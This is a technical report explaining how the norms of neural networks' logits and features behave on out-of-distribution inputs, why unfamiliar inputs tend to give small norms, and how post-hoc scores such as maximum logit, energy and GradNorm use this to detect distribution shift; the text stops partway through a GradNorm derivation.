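# Output norms of neural networks on out-of-distribution data, and their use in detecting distribution shift and deploying models safely

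## Logits, features, norms and the detection problem

An image classifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score, even if the picture belongs to none of them. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, meaning roughly the same source with the same mix of contents, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. OOD detection is the task of telling ID and OOD inputs apart, so that a person or another system can handle the unfamiliar ones. Many detectors use the size of the network's last-layer outputs, which tends to be smaller for unfamiliar inputs, though there are plenty of exceptions.

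ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes in its usual version. None of them is rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, but a classifier trained on those classes must still assign one of them to a picture of rangoli. In the experiments of *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), ImageNet classifiers gave pictures of rangoli and microscope images many unrelated labels. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute this problem to the "closed-set assumption", the common premise that test data come from the same distribution as training data.

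A wrong label does more damage when the network gives it a high probability. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) show a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that gave its answer a probability of 1.0 both on a familiar picture and on one from outside the dataset. Deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, so a confident error passes through without warning.

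### From an image to a prediction

Inside the classifier, a stack of layers turns the pixel values into a feature vector h, the list of activations (output values) of the last hidden layer. One more layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b:

f = Wh + b

The entries of f are the logits, one raw score per class. Each row of W belongs to one class, and the logit for that class is the dot product of that row and h, plus a bias. In ViT-B/16, one of the image models that Shin and Kim examined, h has 768 entries and f has 1,000.

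The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class i,

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the largest pᵢ, and that largest value is the softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP).

A norm measures the length of a vector. The Euclidean or L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the L2 norm is √5, about 2.24, and the L1 norm is 3. In this report, the "feature norm" is the length of h and the "logit norm" is the length of f, both Euclidean unless stated otherwise. Wei and colleagues track the L2 norm of the logits, while Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score images by the L1 norm of the features.

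The feature norm and the logit norm are related but not interchangeable. Doubling h doubles Wh and leaves b unchanged, so a larger feature norm usually means a larger logit norm. But moving h along a direction that W maps to zero can change the feature norm without changing any logit.

### What scaling does to confidence

Wei and colleagues write the logit vector as a length times a direction, f = ‖f‖ · f̂, where f̂ is a vector of length 1. The direction alone settles which class wins. The length affects how confident the softmax looks, as a three-class example makes plain:

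| Logits | Logit norm | Class probabilities | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2, 0), the middle row times 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.40 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2.24 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67 |
| (10, 5, 0), the middle row times 5 | 11.18 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0.99 |

The predicted label is the first class in every row, so the label alone cannot distinguish the rows. A reader who saw only the confidence might accept the last row and reject the first.

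The reason takes one line of algebra. Let c be the winning class, and divide the top and bottom of its softmax fraction by exp(f_c). This gives

p_c = 1 / Σᵢ exp(−(f_c − fᵢ))

so the confidence depends only on the gaps between the winning logit and the others. Multiplying all the logits by some s > 1 multiplies every gap by s. No gap is negative, since c is the winner, so no term in the sum can grow and p_c cannot fall. As s increases, the confidence climbs towards 1, provided no other class ties with the winner. As s shrinks to zero, it falls to 1/k for k classes, here one third.

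Norm and confidence are different signals. Adding 10 to each logit in the middle row gives (12, 11, 10), which has a norm of about 19.1 but the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Changing the vector to (1.58, 1.58, 0) instead keeps the norm at 2.24 but makes two classes tie, which lowers the confidence to 0.45. A short enough logit vector guarantees low confidence, but low confidence can also occur with a long one.

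### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, inputs change in appearance or frequency between training and test, but the correct label for each stays the same. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines this as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, with no change in P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given an input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

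Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to none of the training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. A better classifier might cope with the dark street, but no cat-and-dog classifier can label the airplane correctly, because "airplane" is not one of its classes.

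Researchers define "OOD" in different ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of benchmarks, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, because the correct label is still "dog". A broader definition counts the photograph as OOD because it comes from a different distribution, so whether a detector is right to flag it depends on the definition.

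Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly do not. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears, for which a meerkat is near-OOD and a photographed house number is far-OOD. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets for CIFAR-10 by content, putting other pictures of objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. They found no clear way to sort the test sets for ImageNet by meaning, because its 1,000 classes are so varied, so they grouped them by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near group partly because of how the group was chosen.

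### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong predictions and changed streams

Detecting OOD inputs is different from detecting wrong predictions. The ape-and-bear classifier may correctly label a picture of an ape breed that was absent from training, and it may mislabel an ordinary bear as "ape". An ideal OOD detector, in the broad sense, would flag the first picture and accept the second, which is the opposite of what a user worried about mistakes would want. Under semantic shift this conflict disappears, because every available label is wrong.

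Jaeger and colleagues object on these grounds to the usual way of evaluating detectors. They argue that most work on OOD detection states its main purpose as detecting classifier failures, but then measures success against an "outlier" label unrelated to whether the classifier failed. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) respond in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* with two scores, one for familiarity and one for trust in the predicted label. The system accepts a prediction only if it clears a separate threshold on each score.

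The distribution of incoming data can change even when no individual input is OOD. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated one such change by removing a share of one class from the test data. The remaining images were all ordinary, but the class proportions had changed. Their method uses a statistical test to compare a batch of incoming data with a reference batch, so it cannot decide whether any particular input is OOD. They note that distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly, so a positive result does not necessarily indicate a problem.

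### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector for single inputs computes a detection score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. It classifies x as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) ≥ τ and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The score can be softmax confidence or a norm, for example. A detector is post-hoc if it computes the score from a trained network without retraining it. Setting the threshold requires no OOD examples, and a common choice is the value that accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs.

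Suppose that twenty ID images and ten OOD images pass through such a detector, with these scores:

- ID: ten images at 0.95, nine at 0.70, one at 0.45
- OOD: one image at 0.99, two at 0.80, seven at 0.50

A threshold of 0.70 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images (95%) and three of the ten OOD images (30%). The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so it is 30% here, and a lower value is better.

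AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Here, comparing every ID image with every OOD image gives 200 pairs. The ten ID images at 0.95 each outscore nine OOD images, for 90 pairs. The nine at 0.70 each outscore seven, for another 63, and the one at 0.45 outscores none. The AUROC is therefore 153/200, or 0.765. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

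The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If one ID image's score drops from 0.70 to 0.45, the AUROC falls slightly to 0.73, but FPR95 rises from 30% to 100%, because the threshold must drop to 0.45 to keep 95% of the ID images, and every OOD image scores above that. The tiny sample exaggerates the jump, but FPR95 does depend heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all of them.

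Published FPR95 figures also follow two conventions. Wei and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the original example, the detector would have to catch all ten OOD images, including the one at 0.99, and would therefore reject all twenty ID images. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

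### The softmax-confidence baseline

This line of work began with Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They tested whether the simplest available score, the softmax confidence of an ordinary trained classifier, could detect errors and OOD inputs. For errors on in-distribution test images, the AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

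| Training data | OOD data | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| MNIST | Random Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| MNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
| Newspaper text | Weblog text | 0.61 | 93% |

In the noise row, the digit classifier was on average 91% confident about random noise, so its confidence can't be read as a probability of being right. Yet a randomly chosen digit outscored a random noise image about nine times in ten, because confidence on real digits was usually higher still. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax confidence is a poor absolute measure of certainty but is useful for ranking. Ranking by confidence worked poorly in the weblog row, where the task was to tag parts of speech. By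 their account, the weblog sentences were unusually close to the newspaper sentences in the training data.

In a large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, plain softmax confidence was the best method overall for detecting actual failures across many kinds of shift. Shin and Kim still treat it as the standard baseline for that purpose in 2026. It has more room for improvement as an OOD detector. For an ImageNet classifier, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.760 on near-OOD data and 0.852 on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 0.803 for near and 0.778 for far, so far-OOD images are not always easier to detect.

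Part of the baseline's apparent weakness comes from how benchmarks score detectors. A benchmark that expects a detector to accept every in-distribution image penalises it for giving low scores to images the classifier gets wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared softmax confidence on ImageNet with GradNorm, which scores images by the size of the network's gradients. The FPR95 of softmax confidence was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

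## Why unfamiliar inputs often produce small norms

Softmax confidence can rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones partly because trained networks tend to give unfamiliar inputs shorter feature and logit vectors. Recent work still treats this as an observation about well-trained models. *DAVIS* (2026) says that the mean feature magnitude over ID inputs is at least as large as the mean over OOD inputs, which allows many individual exceptions. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them compatible with one another, but none proves that every OOD input has a small norm.

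### Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger logits

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. If y is the correct class, the loss in terms of the logits is

L = −f_y + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Its derivatives are

∂L/∂f_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂fⱼ = pⱼ for every other class j

Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the first derivative is always negative and the others are always positive. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising the correct logit relative to the rest, even after the network has classified the example correctly, though the gradient shrinks as p_y approaches 1.

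To see what happens to the length alone, write the logits as f = s·u, with a fixed direction u and a length s. Then

dL/ds = Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ − u_y

The sum is a weighted average of the entries of u. If the correct class has the largest entry, the average is smaller than u_y, so the derivative is negative and lengthening the vector always lowers the loss. For a misclassified example, the derivative can be positive. The table uses the same three logit vectors as the earlier softmax example.

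| Logits | Loss if the first class is correct | Loss if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2, 0) | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| (10, 5, 0) | 0.007 | 5.01 |

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average feature norm on test images from all ten during training. The norms were similar for every class at the start, but they then grew much more for the six known classes than for the four unseen ones. The final layer's weights also grew, despite weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero.

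Vaze and colleagues explain the gap using hard training examples. When the network may well misclassify a training image, cross-entropy pushes down the logits of the incorrect classes, and shortening the feature vector is one way to do that. They say it is the only way in a simplified network with two features and no biases, and they found the same behaviour with 128 features. They suggest that the network will treat images of unseen classes like hard training images, but this is an analogy, since unseen classes contribute nothing to the loss.

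Park and colleagues object that the argument is not general. They trained a network with weight decay that lowered its feature norms overall, and the ID and OOD norms still separated clearly, so growth on familiar data can't be the whole explanation. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because weight decay acts on weights that all inputs share, while cross-entropy pushes norms up only for training images and similar inputs. ID norms could therefore end up larger even while every norm falls.

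A norm is "small" only relative to the norms that the same network gives to familiar inputs, because the absolute size of those norms depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured the mean feature norm over the training set. Under squared-error loss with weight decay, it settled near a fixed value for each combination of network and dataset, about 1.05 for a five-layer network on MNIST. When Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, the norm returned to the same value. Under cross-entropy alone, it stayed roughly ten times higher.

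### Features that training leaves behind

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that in a network with random starting weights, the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images cluster near a single point, F*. Training pulls the ID features away from that point and leaves the features of OOD images, which are not in the training data, close to it. They call F* the feature space singularity and use an input's distance from it as a detection score.

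The mechanism is that different images share the same weights. When gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a training image xₘ, the features of any other image x shift as well. Summed over the training set, the features F(x) move at the rate

dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ K(x, xₘ) gₘ

gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xₘ. K(x, xₘ) is the product of two gradients, which describe how the weights affect the features of x and of xₘ, so it acts as a measure of similarity between x and xₘ. The gₘ are the same for every x, so differences in how much F(x) changes come from K. If x is not similar to any training image in this sense, K is small and F(x) changes little.

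In a small network that Huang and colleagues trained on MNIST, the features of digits and clothing images were indistinguishable before training. During training, the digit features moved faster and separated from the clothing features. In a face-recognition network, non-faces were closest to F*, followed by low-quality faces and then high-quality faces.

This result concerns distance from F* rather than from zero, so a feature vector close to F* has a small norm only if F* itself is near zero. Huang and colleagues also restrict their observation to OOD inputs with bounded norms, which matters because the outputs of some networks grow without limit far from the data.

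The features of familiar inputs can form a regular arrangement called neural collapse. According to Rupa, the features of each class contract to their class mean, the class means spread out symmetrically around the overall mean, and the final layer's weight vectors line up with them. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the overall mean, approaches −1/(K − 1). The angle therefore approaches 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.

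This geometry suggests why an ambiguous input might have a short feature vector. Suppose there are three classes, with centred means of length 1. A vector halfway between two of the means has length 0.5, and an equal blend of all three has length 0. But neural collapse describes only the training data, so an OOD input's features could also lie in the direction of one class mean and twice as far out. Ordinary training may also stop well short of collapse. In Rupa's experiments, a network trained with cross-entropy alone had not collapsed after 600 passes through the data, although it had classified every training image correctly since the tenth pass.

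### The norm as a hidden classifier's confidence

Park and colleagues offer a different explanation. They show that under certain conditions the L1 norm of the features equals the largest logit of a second classifier hidden inside the network. The norm would then separate ID from OOD inputs for the same reason a classifier's confidence does.

Park and colleagues start with the features h of a hidden layer in a network with ReLU activations, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones alone. If the network has no biases, its logits equal Ch for some matrix C. At the last hidden layer, C is the weight matrix W. At earlier layers, C also depends on the input, because the input determines which later units are off. They replace every positive entry of C with +1 and every other entry with −1 to get a matrix B, and the hidden classifier's logits are Bh. Each logit is the sum of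 the activations where its class has a +1 in B, minus the sum of those where it has a −1.

No hidden logit can exceed the L1 norm, which adds all the activations and subtracts none. The two are equal for a class whose +1s match the active features exactly. The theorem states that the L1 norm converges to the correct class's hidden logit if training aligns the features and weights strongly enough. For any input and any class k, aligned or not,

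0 ≤ ‖h‖₁ − (hidden logit of class k) ≤ max|hᵢ| · ‖sign(h) − b_k‖₁

where b_k is the row of B for class k, and sign(h) has +1 for each active feature and −1 for each inactive one.

A made-up network with four features shows how this can happen. Its three classes have the sign rows (+, +, −, −) for "cat", (−, +, +, −) for "dog" and (−, −, +, +) for "bird". The last column gives the upper limit from the formula.

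| Features | L1 norm | Largest hidden logit | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0, 0), a familiar cat | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), unfamiliar | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 0, 3, 0), unfamiliar | 6 | 0 | 12 |

Both unfamiliar inputs activate a combination of features that fits no class, so the hidden classifier has no confidence in either. The input with weak activations produces a small norm, as expected, but the one with strong activations produces a larger norm than the cat does.

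Park and colleagues derive a corollary that OOD norms are smaller than ID norms, but its assumptions exclude cases like the last row. The hidden classifier's confidence on the OOD input, plus the upper limit on the gap, must be lower than its confidence on every ID input. The weak input meets this condition (0 + 4 < 5), but the strong one does not (0 + 12 > 5). The limit grows with the OOD input's largest activation, so the condition assumes part of what the corollary is meant to establish. To argue that classifiers are less confident on OOD inputs, Park and colleagues rely on earlier theory that has its own regularity conditions.

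Their measurements support a close but inexact link between norm and hidden confidence. As a network with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, its hidden classifiers became more accurate and the gap between norm and hidden logit shrank. In another CIFAR-10 network, the largest hidden logit had an average AUROC of 0.942 as a detection score, against 0.924 for the L1 norm, so the two are not equal on every input.

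On ImageNet, the L1 norm reached 0.871 in one network but only 0.580 in another, where it was taken from the hidden layer of an added module. Park and colleagues attribute such failures to the fact that the norm doesn't count inactive features, and they propose a "negative-aware" norm that does. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) also reports feature norms that violate the basic assumptions of this kind of score, and suggests that the score may need special training schemes.

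### How much the labels matter

The hidden-classifier theorem doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so Park and colleagues tested whether the norm gap depends on it. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 under five labelling schemes. They compared the L1 feature norms on CIFAR-10 with those on six OOD datasets, including textures, scenes and house numbers.

| Labels | Do norms separate OOD images from training images? | Does the separation carry over to new CIFAR-10 images? |
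|---|---|---|
| The ordinary ten classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for every image, with altered copies of it | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for every image, without copies | Yes | No |
| Random labels, 0 or 1 | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | There is none to carry over |

Networks trained on random labels still gave their training images larger norms than unfamiliar images, so the classes don't need to be meaningful. But the network does need to learn some distinction between images. When every image had the same label, the images all activated nearly the same set of features, and the norm did not separate training images from unfamiliar ones.

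However, a detector must recognise new ID images, and training on random labels did not help with that. A network can fit random labels only by memorising individual images, so a large norm then indicates little more than that an image was in the training set. The separation carried over to new ID images when the images in each training class shared a subject or were copies of the same original. Park and colleagues therefore associate telling classes apart with memorisation, and grouping related images with generalisation.

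### Missing features and the familiarity hypothesis

If the norm depends on features that new images share with the training set, a low norm should mean that those features are absent. This is the idea behind the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that logit-based detectors work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A picture of an unknown animal may have many distinctive details, but any that the network has no features for add nothing to the logits.

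Proponents of the hypothesis tested it on a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. On average, images of those classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, compared with six for images of the other four classes. In a second experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to see which features depended on it. Novel objects lowered the largest logit mostly because the features that normally raise it were weak or missing.

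A detector that works this way can raise a false alarm when part of a familiar object is hidden, because that removes familiar features. In a comparison of blurred familiar objects with unblurred novel ones, the AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance, compared with 0.67 without the blurring. The detector should also miss a novel object photographed alongside a familiar one, because the familiar object supplies all the expected features.

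Novel classes that closely resemble known ones are another weak point. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to confuse such classes with familiar ones with high confidence. More specific features may help. In one of the familiarity experiments, adding 80 other CIFAR-100 classes to the training data raised the AUROC for separating ten known and ten unseen classes from 0.76 to 0.89. Images of the unseen classes still activated fewer features than images of the known ones.

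### Reversion to a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, make a broader claim, which covers regression as well as classification. As inputs move further from the training data, they argue, a network's predictions tend towards one constant value. This value is often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that minimises the training loss if the network must ignore its input. For N training labels yᵢ and a loss function L,

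f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

The OCS depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so ten equally common classes get 0.1 each. With squared error, it is the average label. In Gaussian regression, where the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation, the OCS is the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels.

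Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions:

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificially corrupted images |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome (product pictures) | Clip art, artworks and ordinary photographs |
| BREEDS (two datasets, of living and non-living things) | The same classes, but different subclasses |
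| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Images of skin lesions | Images of patients in other countries |
| UTKFace (photographs of faces) | Blurred faces |

The experiments used cross-entropy for ordinary classification, squared error for networks that predict the reward for choosing each class or abstaining, and Gaussian regression for the skin and face data. The networks included convolutional models for images and DistilBERT, a transformer, for text.

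Kang and colleagues measured how far each test set was from the training data by training a separate, simple classifier to tell the two apart. For images, this was a linear classifier trained on features from a pretrained ImageNet network. The "OOD score" was the average probability the classifier gave that the test examples came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They measured the distance between predictions and the OCS with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions, or with squared error for the reward models.

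Predictions moved closer to the OCS as the OOD score rose, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and types of shift. However, the OOD score measures how easy two datasets are to tell apart, not how hard the new one is for the network. A test set made up of one distinctive subset of the training data would score high even though the network might handle it well. To strengthen the shift in the Amazon data, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, which may have made its predictions look more cautious than they would on all reviews. Their study also concerns covariate shift, so it does not directly test images from unseen classes.

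A simpler explanation for cross-entropy classifiers is that the network produces smaller logits on unfamiliar inputs, and small logits give nearly equal probabilities. Gaussian regression can test this explanation because a less confident prediction has a *larger* variance. Kang and colleagues trained Gaussian regression models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, treating the labels as continuous values. If the labels are the digits 0 to 9 in equal numbers, for example, the OCS has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 8.25. As the shift increased, the predicted variance rose towards the OCS, which would not happen if the outputs were simply shrinking.

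### How the signal fades between layers

Kang and colleagues' explanation also involves small norms, but inside the network and not necessarily at its output. Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which is the same for every input. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions. Features of familiar inputs lie mostly along those directions, while features of OOD inputs do so less.

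As a two-dimensional example, suppose W leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.05. The vectors (3, 0.2) and (0.6, 2.9) both have a length of about 3, but W turns them into (3, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.145), with lengths of about 3 and 0.6. If several layers shrink an input in this way, little of its signal remains near the output, and the biases determine most of the prediction.

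Kang and colleagues checked the steps of this account on MNIST digits with increasing rotation and CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise. In the later layers, the average squared length of Wφ fell as the shift grew, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. The share of φ lying in the directions to which W responds most also fell. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the network's output closely matched the OCS. They saw the same trends in a larger ImageNet network tested on sketches and renditions, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale activations.

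They also give a partial theoretical explanation for why the biases match the OCS. In a simplified two-class network with one bias at the end, the learned bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias approximates the OCS if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which is not guaranteed.

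Kang and colleagues found exceptions, which fit the same explanation. They altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. These adversarial images produced larger internal activations than the originals at every layer, and the predictions moved away from the OCS. They suggest the attack may align the features better with the weights.

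The other exception involved a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs reduced its activations and moved its predictions towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, did the opposite. The network also predicted higher ages for noisier photographs. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise added more of a feature that was familiar from training.

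Their main theorem covers a more idealised case: deep ReLU networks without biases, two classes, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If such a network is deep and wide enough, training makes each weight matrix nearly rank one, which means that it responds to essentially a single direction. Suppose that at some layer the OOD features have, on average, a component of at most ε along a particular direction. Then the average size of the output, up to constant factors, is at most

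C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. A companion result gives a lower bound on the average feature norm for training-distribution data, provided the network fits a large enough training set with a clear margin.

For a very deep network, the bound alone does not force OOD outputs below the size required on the training data. Even if the OOD features miss the direction entirely, so that ε is 0, the second term remains, and for a fixed C₂ it approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. C₀, which limits how much the layers together can amplify an input, can't be less than 1, because the theorem's setup requires outputs of size at least 1 from training inputs of length at most 1.

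The theorem does not show that real OOD features miss the narrow direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that they do, reasoning that training never optimises the network on OOD inputs. However, *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) reports that many OOD inputs match certain directions in feature space by accident and produce large logits. For inputs that match the directions in the theorem, ε is large, and the bound gives no reason to expect a small output.

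## Detection scores computed from a trained network

A post-hoc detector uses a network's tendency to produce smaller outputs on unfamiliar inputs. It computes a single score for each input from the logits, the features or both, without changing the network. The main scores differ in how much of the output they keep and in how they combine its size with the class probabilities. Every score below is written so that a higher value means a more familiar input.

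### The largest logit

The smallest change to the softmax-confidence baseline is to skip the softmax and use the winning logit itself:

S(x) = maxᵢ fᵢ

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) tested this detector on high-resolution images from hundreds of classes, on images with several labels each, and on segmentation, where a network labels every part of an image. It beat earlier detectors on all three tasks.

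A large number of classes gives the maximum logit an advantage over softmax confidence. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives an image of a familiar dog a logit of 10 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for everything else. The two breeds split the probability, so the softmax confidence is only 0.49. An unfamiliar image with one logit of 7 and zeros elsewhere gets 0.52. Softmax confidence ranks the unfamiliar image higher, while the maximum logit ranks the dog higher, 10 to 7. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) starts from the observation, consistent with this example, that the two scores often perform alike on CIFAR-10 but the maximum logit can do much better on ImageNet.

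### Energy and what softmax discards

The energy score uses all the logits:

S(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) named the energy score after energy-based models, which assign low energy to likely inputs and high energy to unlikely ones. The energy is the negative of the formula above, so familiar inputs should have low energy and a high energy score.

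| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 2 | 2.41 |
| (12, 11, 10) | 0.67 | 12 | 12.41 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.33 | 2 | 3.10 |

The first two rows differ only by the 10 added to every logit, which softmax discards and the other two scores keep. Taking the logarithm of the softmax confidence p_max shows how the three scores are related:

energy score = maximum logit − log p_max

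Since p_max is at most 1, the last term adds to the score, and adds more when the network is *less* confident. This is why the three-way tie in the last row gets a higher energy score than (2, 1, 0), although its largest logit is no bigger. With k classes, the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log k, which is about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

Liu and colleagues compared the energy score with softmax confidence on a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's softmax confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photographed house number, but its energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, using the energy score instead of softmax confidence cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and softmax confidence had the better AUROC on textures (0.885 against 0.852) and house numbers (0.919 against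 0.910). Much of the gain was therefore around the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

Whether the common level of the logits carries any information about familiarity is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of ID data, and a short calculation partly supports them. If one small gradient step of size η acted directly on the logits of a training example with correct class y, the energy score would change by about

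η · [p_y(1 − p_y) − Σⱼ pⱼ²], summing over the other classes j

Training tends to raise the energy score of images whose correct class already has the highest probability. But cross-entropy depends only on the differences between an image's logits, so adding 10 to every logit of one image and subtracting 10 from every logit of another changes both energy scores but not the loss. Liu and colleagues describe energy as "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are. That holds if the classifier is treated as an energy-based model of its inputs, but ordinary training doesn't require it to be one.

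The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax confidence ignores. The level is useful when familiar inputs tend to produce higher logits, but it adds noise when it varies for other reasons. It is mostly noise for detecting the classifier's own mistakes, because those depend on the gap between the top classes. The logits (12, 11.9, 0) have a high energy score of 12.64, even though the top two classes are almost equally likely. The logits (5, 0, 0) have a much lower energy score, 5.01, and a softmax confidence of 0.99. In the benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, simple probability scores detected misclassified images best, for both convolutional networks and transformers. The level can also mislead on OOD data. With Swin-B, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, *DAVIS* reports an average AUROC of 0.62 for energy and 0.82 for softmax confidence.

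### The feature norm and GradNorm

The plain feature norm needs no logits, and so no classes. In its L1 form it is

S(x) = ‖h‖₁ = Σᵢ |hᵢ|

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) tested this score on a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet, with four OOD datasets: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and from Places, and textures. Its average AUROC was 0.747, lower than the 0.793 for plain softmax confidence.

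The GradNorm score is the L1 norm of the gradient, with respect to the last layer's weights W, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution u and the network's prediction p. The distribution u gives each of k classes a probability of 1/k. The divergence is zero when the prediction is uniform and grows as the prediction becomes more concentrated. GradNorm equals the feature norm multiplied by a measure of how concentrated the prediction is.

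The gradient takes two steps. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of class c is p_c − 1/k. The weight W_cᵢ contributes to that logit by multiplying the feature hᵢ, so the derivative with respect to the weight is (p_c − 1/k)hᵢ. Adding up the absolute values over all the weights gives a product:

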